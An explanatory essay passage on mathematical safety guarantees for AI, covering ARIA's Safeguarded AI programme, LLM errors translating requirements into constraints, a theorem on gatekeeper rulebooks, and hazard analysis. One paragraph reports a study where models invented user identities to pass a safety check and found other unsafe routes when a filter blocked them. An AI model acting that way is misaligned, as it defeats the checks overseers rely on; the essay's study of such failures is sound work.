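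Her reply only partly answers the objection that the problem has moved. A proof gives no reason to believe that $W$ lies inside $M$, so people still have to find that out by observation. But moving the problem can make it easier, because anyone with a stopwatch can measure whether a shuttle takes more than 12 minutes to cross, while nobody can measure whether a neural network is "safe". This is progress for machines with well-understood physics. Other critics asked how anyone would build a conservative model of human psychology, and Ammann accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

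She adds that engineers can monitor a system in use and switch to a backup if the world differs from the model. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the proof about braking holds only if the brakes work as well as the engineers assumed. Anyone who relies on the proof therefore has a reason to keep checking the brakes.

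### ARIA changes its programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this proposal. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could control safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what the AI proposes.

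In a 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that part to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

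ARIA later also dropped a planned funding call for uses in physical systems. According to ARIA's main web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. By May 2026, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director. In the revised statement of the programme's aims, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

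The first focus is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An American programme had already shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The current funding call requires teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they mean to resist, and a separate team will attack each verified system (see ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*).

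ARIA's change postpones much of the test of Dickson's argument, because software is the easiest place to make the model match the world. The code and the processor's rules largely determine what a program does. The change doesn't prove Dickson right, since ARIA didn't give the difficulty of modelling physical systems as a reason for it. Ammann still intends to move on to physical systems, and ARIA let the first projects on them continue.

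Ammann also expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will need to examine those carefully, even if they never read the proofs. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about the world model, though Ammann thinks better tools can help with the task.

### Turning sentences into constraints

Writing a constraint means translating a requirement from ordinary language into a formal one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of language models that carry out tasks by choosing actions, including studies of how well such models make this translation. A translation is syntactically correct if it follows the grammar of the formal language, and semantically correct if it also means what the person meant. If a model turns the shuttle operator's 12 minutes into 2, the translation can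 be syntactically correct but is semantically wrong.

Leading models produced syntactically correct formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often had the wrong meaning. On the Planetarium benchmark, models translate descriptions of planning problems into a planning language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced syntactically valid translations in 96.1% of cases and semantically correct ones in 24.8%. The best model with special training produced semantically correct translations in 34.2% of cases.

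These percentages come from one benchmark and are probably too low for current models. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty. But they found no study with an open-ended range of tasks in which fewer than 10% of translations had the wrong meaning.

Newer results on constraint programs are much better. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, reports tests on CP-Bench, a set of 101 problems described in plain language. The best fixed procedure for prompting a language model solved about 70%. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could run its own program, read the errors and try again, solved all 101. In *CP-Agent* (2025), Szeider explains that the agent never saw the reference programs used to judge its answers.

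An agent can get a perfect score on CP-Bench without getting all the constraints right. The reference program checks only the answer, so a program that lacks a constraint still passes if its answer happens to satisfy it. Suppose an agent forgot the rule that shuttles going the same way must start 3 minutes apart. Its program might still return start times of 0, 3 and 15 today, then start shuttles A and B together tomorrow.

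CP-Bench also gives the agent a description of the whole problem, so it measures how well the agent translates known requirements but not whether it can discover others. An agent that correctly translated every sentence of the shuttle operator's rules would still not know about B's speed limit, because no sentence mentioned it.

Before the tests, Szeider's team had to clarify 31 ambiguous descriptions and correct 19 of the reference programs, which are meant to define the right answers. Those 19 were almost a fifth of the programs, although the problems came from established collections and university courses. This suggests that experts also get constraints wrong, even in small puzzles with complete instructions. Some of the corrections may have been minor, and safety engineers check their work more thoroughly, so this isn't an error rate for them. The cleanup may also have made the benchmark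 easier, which could explain part of the agent's improvement over 70%.

### How a wrong constraint passes the checks

Suppose a language model translates the shuttle operator's rule about opposing shuttles as "if C starts after an eastbound shuttle, C must start at least 12 minutes later". This is correct when C goes last, but it leaves out the other half of the rule, which applies when an eastbound shuttle follows C. The solver can now start A and C at minute 0 and B at minute 3.

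| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | The constraint with the grammar of the language | Passes |
| Solver | The timetable with the translated constraints | Feasible, with the least possible waiting |
| Independent checker | The same timetable with the same constraints | Passes |
| Second solver | Other timetables with the same constraints | Finds nothing better |
| Simulation | The positions of the shuttles, minute by minute | A and C meet head-on at minute 5 |

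The first four checks all use the faulty translation, so they agree. The simulation reveals the error because it calculates the shuttles' positions without using the constraint.

A constraint that is too strict usually gets noticed, because shuttles wait for no reason or the solver finds no timetable. Here, a missing constraint cuts the total waiting time from 18 minutes to 3, so the operator might mistake the faulty program for an improvement. A solver looking for the best timetable will also tend to use any gap in the rules that saves time.

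Language models that pursue a goal can find such gaps too. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service tasks in which a filter blocked up to 94% of the models' unsafe actions. Some models invented user identities to get past a check, and others found another unsafe route when the filter blocked the first. In most settings, the models still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. The remaining tasks include some that the models failed without doing any harm, so these figures don't give an accident rate.

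### What the rulebook theorem rules out

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves the claim in its title, which seems to settle whether the constraints can be written down completely. Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action, such as opening a safe. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook, and every program the rulebook approves must have a certificate that a checker can verify in finite time.

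Let $S$ be the set of all safe programs and $A$ the set that the rulebook approves. The theorem is that no such rulebook gives $A = S$. To prove it, we take any program $Q$ and build a second program that runs $Q$ in isolation and opens the safe if $Q$ ever stops. The second program is safe exactly when $Q$ runs forever.

Suppose a rulebook had a certificate, checkable by computer, for every safe program and for no unsafe one. For any program $Q$, we could write a second program that simulates $Q$ and does something unsafe once $Q$ stops. The second program would be safe exactly when $Q$ never stops. We could then find out whether $Q$ stops by running it while searching for a certificate for the second program, because eventually either $Q$ would stop or the certificate would turn up. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it stops, so the rulebook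 can't exist.

The same reasoning doesn't rule out $A \subset S$, where every approved program is safe but some safe programs are refused. A gatekeeper could approve only programs that contain no instruction to open the safe. It would then refuse Pérez-Acle's example, a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. Mathematicians have believed for centuries that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. Refusing the program may mean losing a harmless one, but it hurts nobody.

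A longer rulebook can approve more safe programs, but never all of them. Pérez-Acle proves that if a rulebook of $n$ bits never approves an unsafe program, it fails to approve some safe program only about $n$ bits long. He also shows that judging programs only on, say, their first million steps would make every case decidable. For some programs, however, any checker that is always right takes about as long as running them.

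In practice, the gatekeeper may not need to approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows that it can work if some checkable list includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. He tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from specially constructed programs, not typical ones. The difficulty doesn't arise for the shuttles, because there are only 4,096 possible timetables and a computer can check each of them.

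The theorem also assumes that the gatekeeper already knows exactly what is forbidden. It is about recognising programs that obey a known rule, so we can't use it to check whether an important rule is missing. A complete constraint set, one that rules out every unsafe decision, is easy to write if the service doesn't have to be useful. For example, an operator can prevent collisions between shuttles by allowing only one on the line. It is harder to find a set that still allows a useful service, and to know that nothing is missing from it.

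### Looking for missing constraints

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could hurt someone. In one method, which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, a team goes through the quantities in a design and asks what would happen if each were higher, lower, earlier or later than planned. If shuttle B takes longer than planned to cross, C can enter while B is still on the track. The team would ask what might slow a shuttle down, and somebody might mention speed limits. Even if nobody did, the team would know that a slow crossing is dangerous and could ask for a detector.

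This is much like the direct search for threats that Hatfield-Dodds prefers to building world models, but engineers can do both, using a hazard analysis to decide what the model has to include. A team can still overlook a hazard, and working through a long list may make its members too confident that they haven't.

People who work with a system often know things that its designers don't. B had no drivers, but drivers would have known that it was slow. An ARIA-funded team studying medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry for its work on mathematical models. Such experts may not be able to read a constraint program, so it helps to show them finished timetables, including strange ones, and ask what is wrong with them. Ammann wants tools that produce such unusual cases and reveal hidden assumptions.

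Reusing an expert's program can also prevent omissions. *CP-Model-Zoo* (2025) gave three chatbots a small puzzle to turn into a constraint program, and one of the mistakes was a missing constraint. The paper instead proposes a search tool that takes a description in ordinary language and finds the closest existing program in a database. The user still has to notice if the new problem has a rule that the old one didn't.

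A solver can search for counterexamples. The engineer describes an accident, such as two shuttles travelling in opposite directions on the track, and asks for a timetable that satisfies all the constraints and still leads to it. With the faulty translation, the solver finds one immediately. With the correct rules and 10-minute crossings, it proves that none exists. If the engineer then lets the crossing time vary, the solver finds that a collision is possible when B takes more than 12 minutes, so the engineer knows to measure B's crossing time at the track.

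*CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) automates part of this work. Some of its AI agents write constraint programs, while others write separate programs to check whether the results make sense. On 100 problems, it performed substantially better than earlier methods. But both groups of agents start from the same problem description, so a requirement missing from it is likely to be missing from both the program and the check.

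*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing decisions against the worst conditions within a chosen range, as a way to include risks that nobody has modelled. This can work only if the range is wide enough. Testing crossing times of 9 to 11 minutes would again have missed the danger from B.

Some assumptions are true when engineers check them and become false later. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a self-driving car has to keep checking whether the conditions under which engineers approved it still hold. AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings don't solve this by themselves, because they usually contain no explicit statement of those conditions. For example, a car may have learned that crashes are more common in fog but have no rule for how poor visibility can get before it should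 stop.

Monitoring also needs a response chosen in advance. Dai and colleagues would give a system more autonomy only if each safety property has a measurable warning sign, a planned action and a person responsible for dealing with problems. On the shuttle line, the warning sign could be that a detector still shows B on the track after minute 13, and the planned action would be to hold C. This works whether B is delayed by a speed limit, a flat battery or a passenger holding the door, so nobody has to predict the cause.

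The brakes are harder to monitor, because running at a steady speed doesn't show how well a shuttle can stop. The operator could have each shuttle brake briefly before it reaches full speed and compare the measured braking rate with the one assumed in the proof. A shuttle that brakes more weakly than the proof assumes should slow down until it can stop within the distance its sensors cover.
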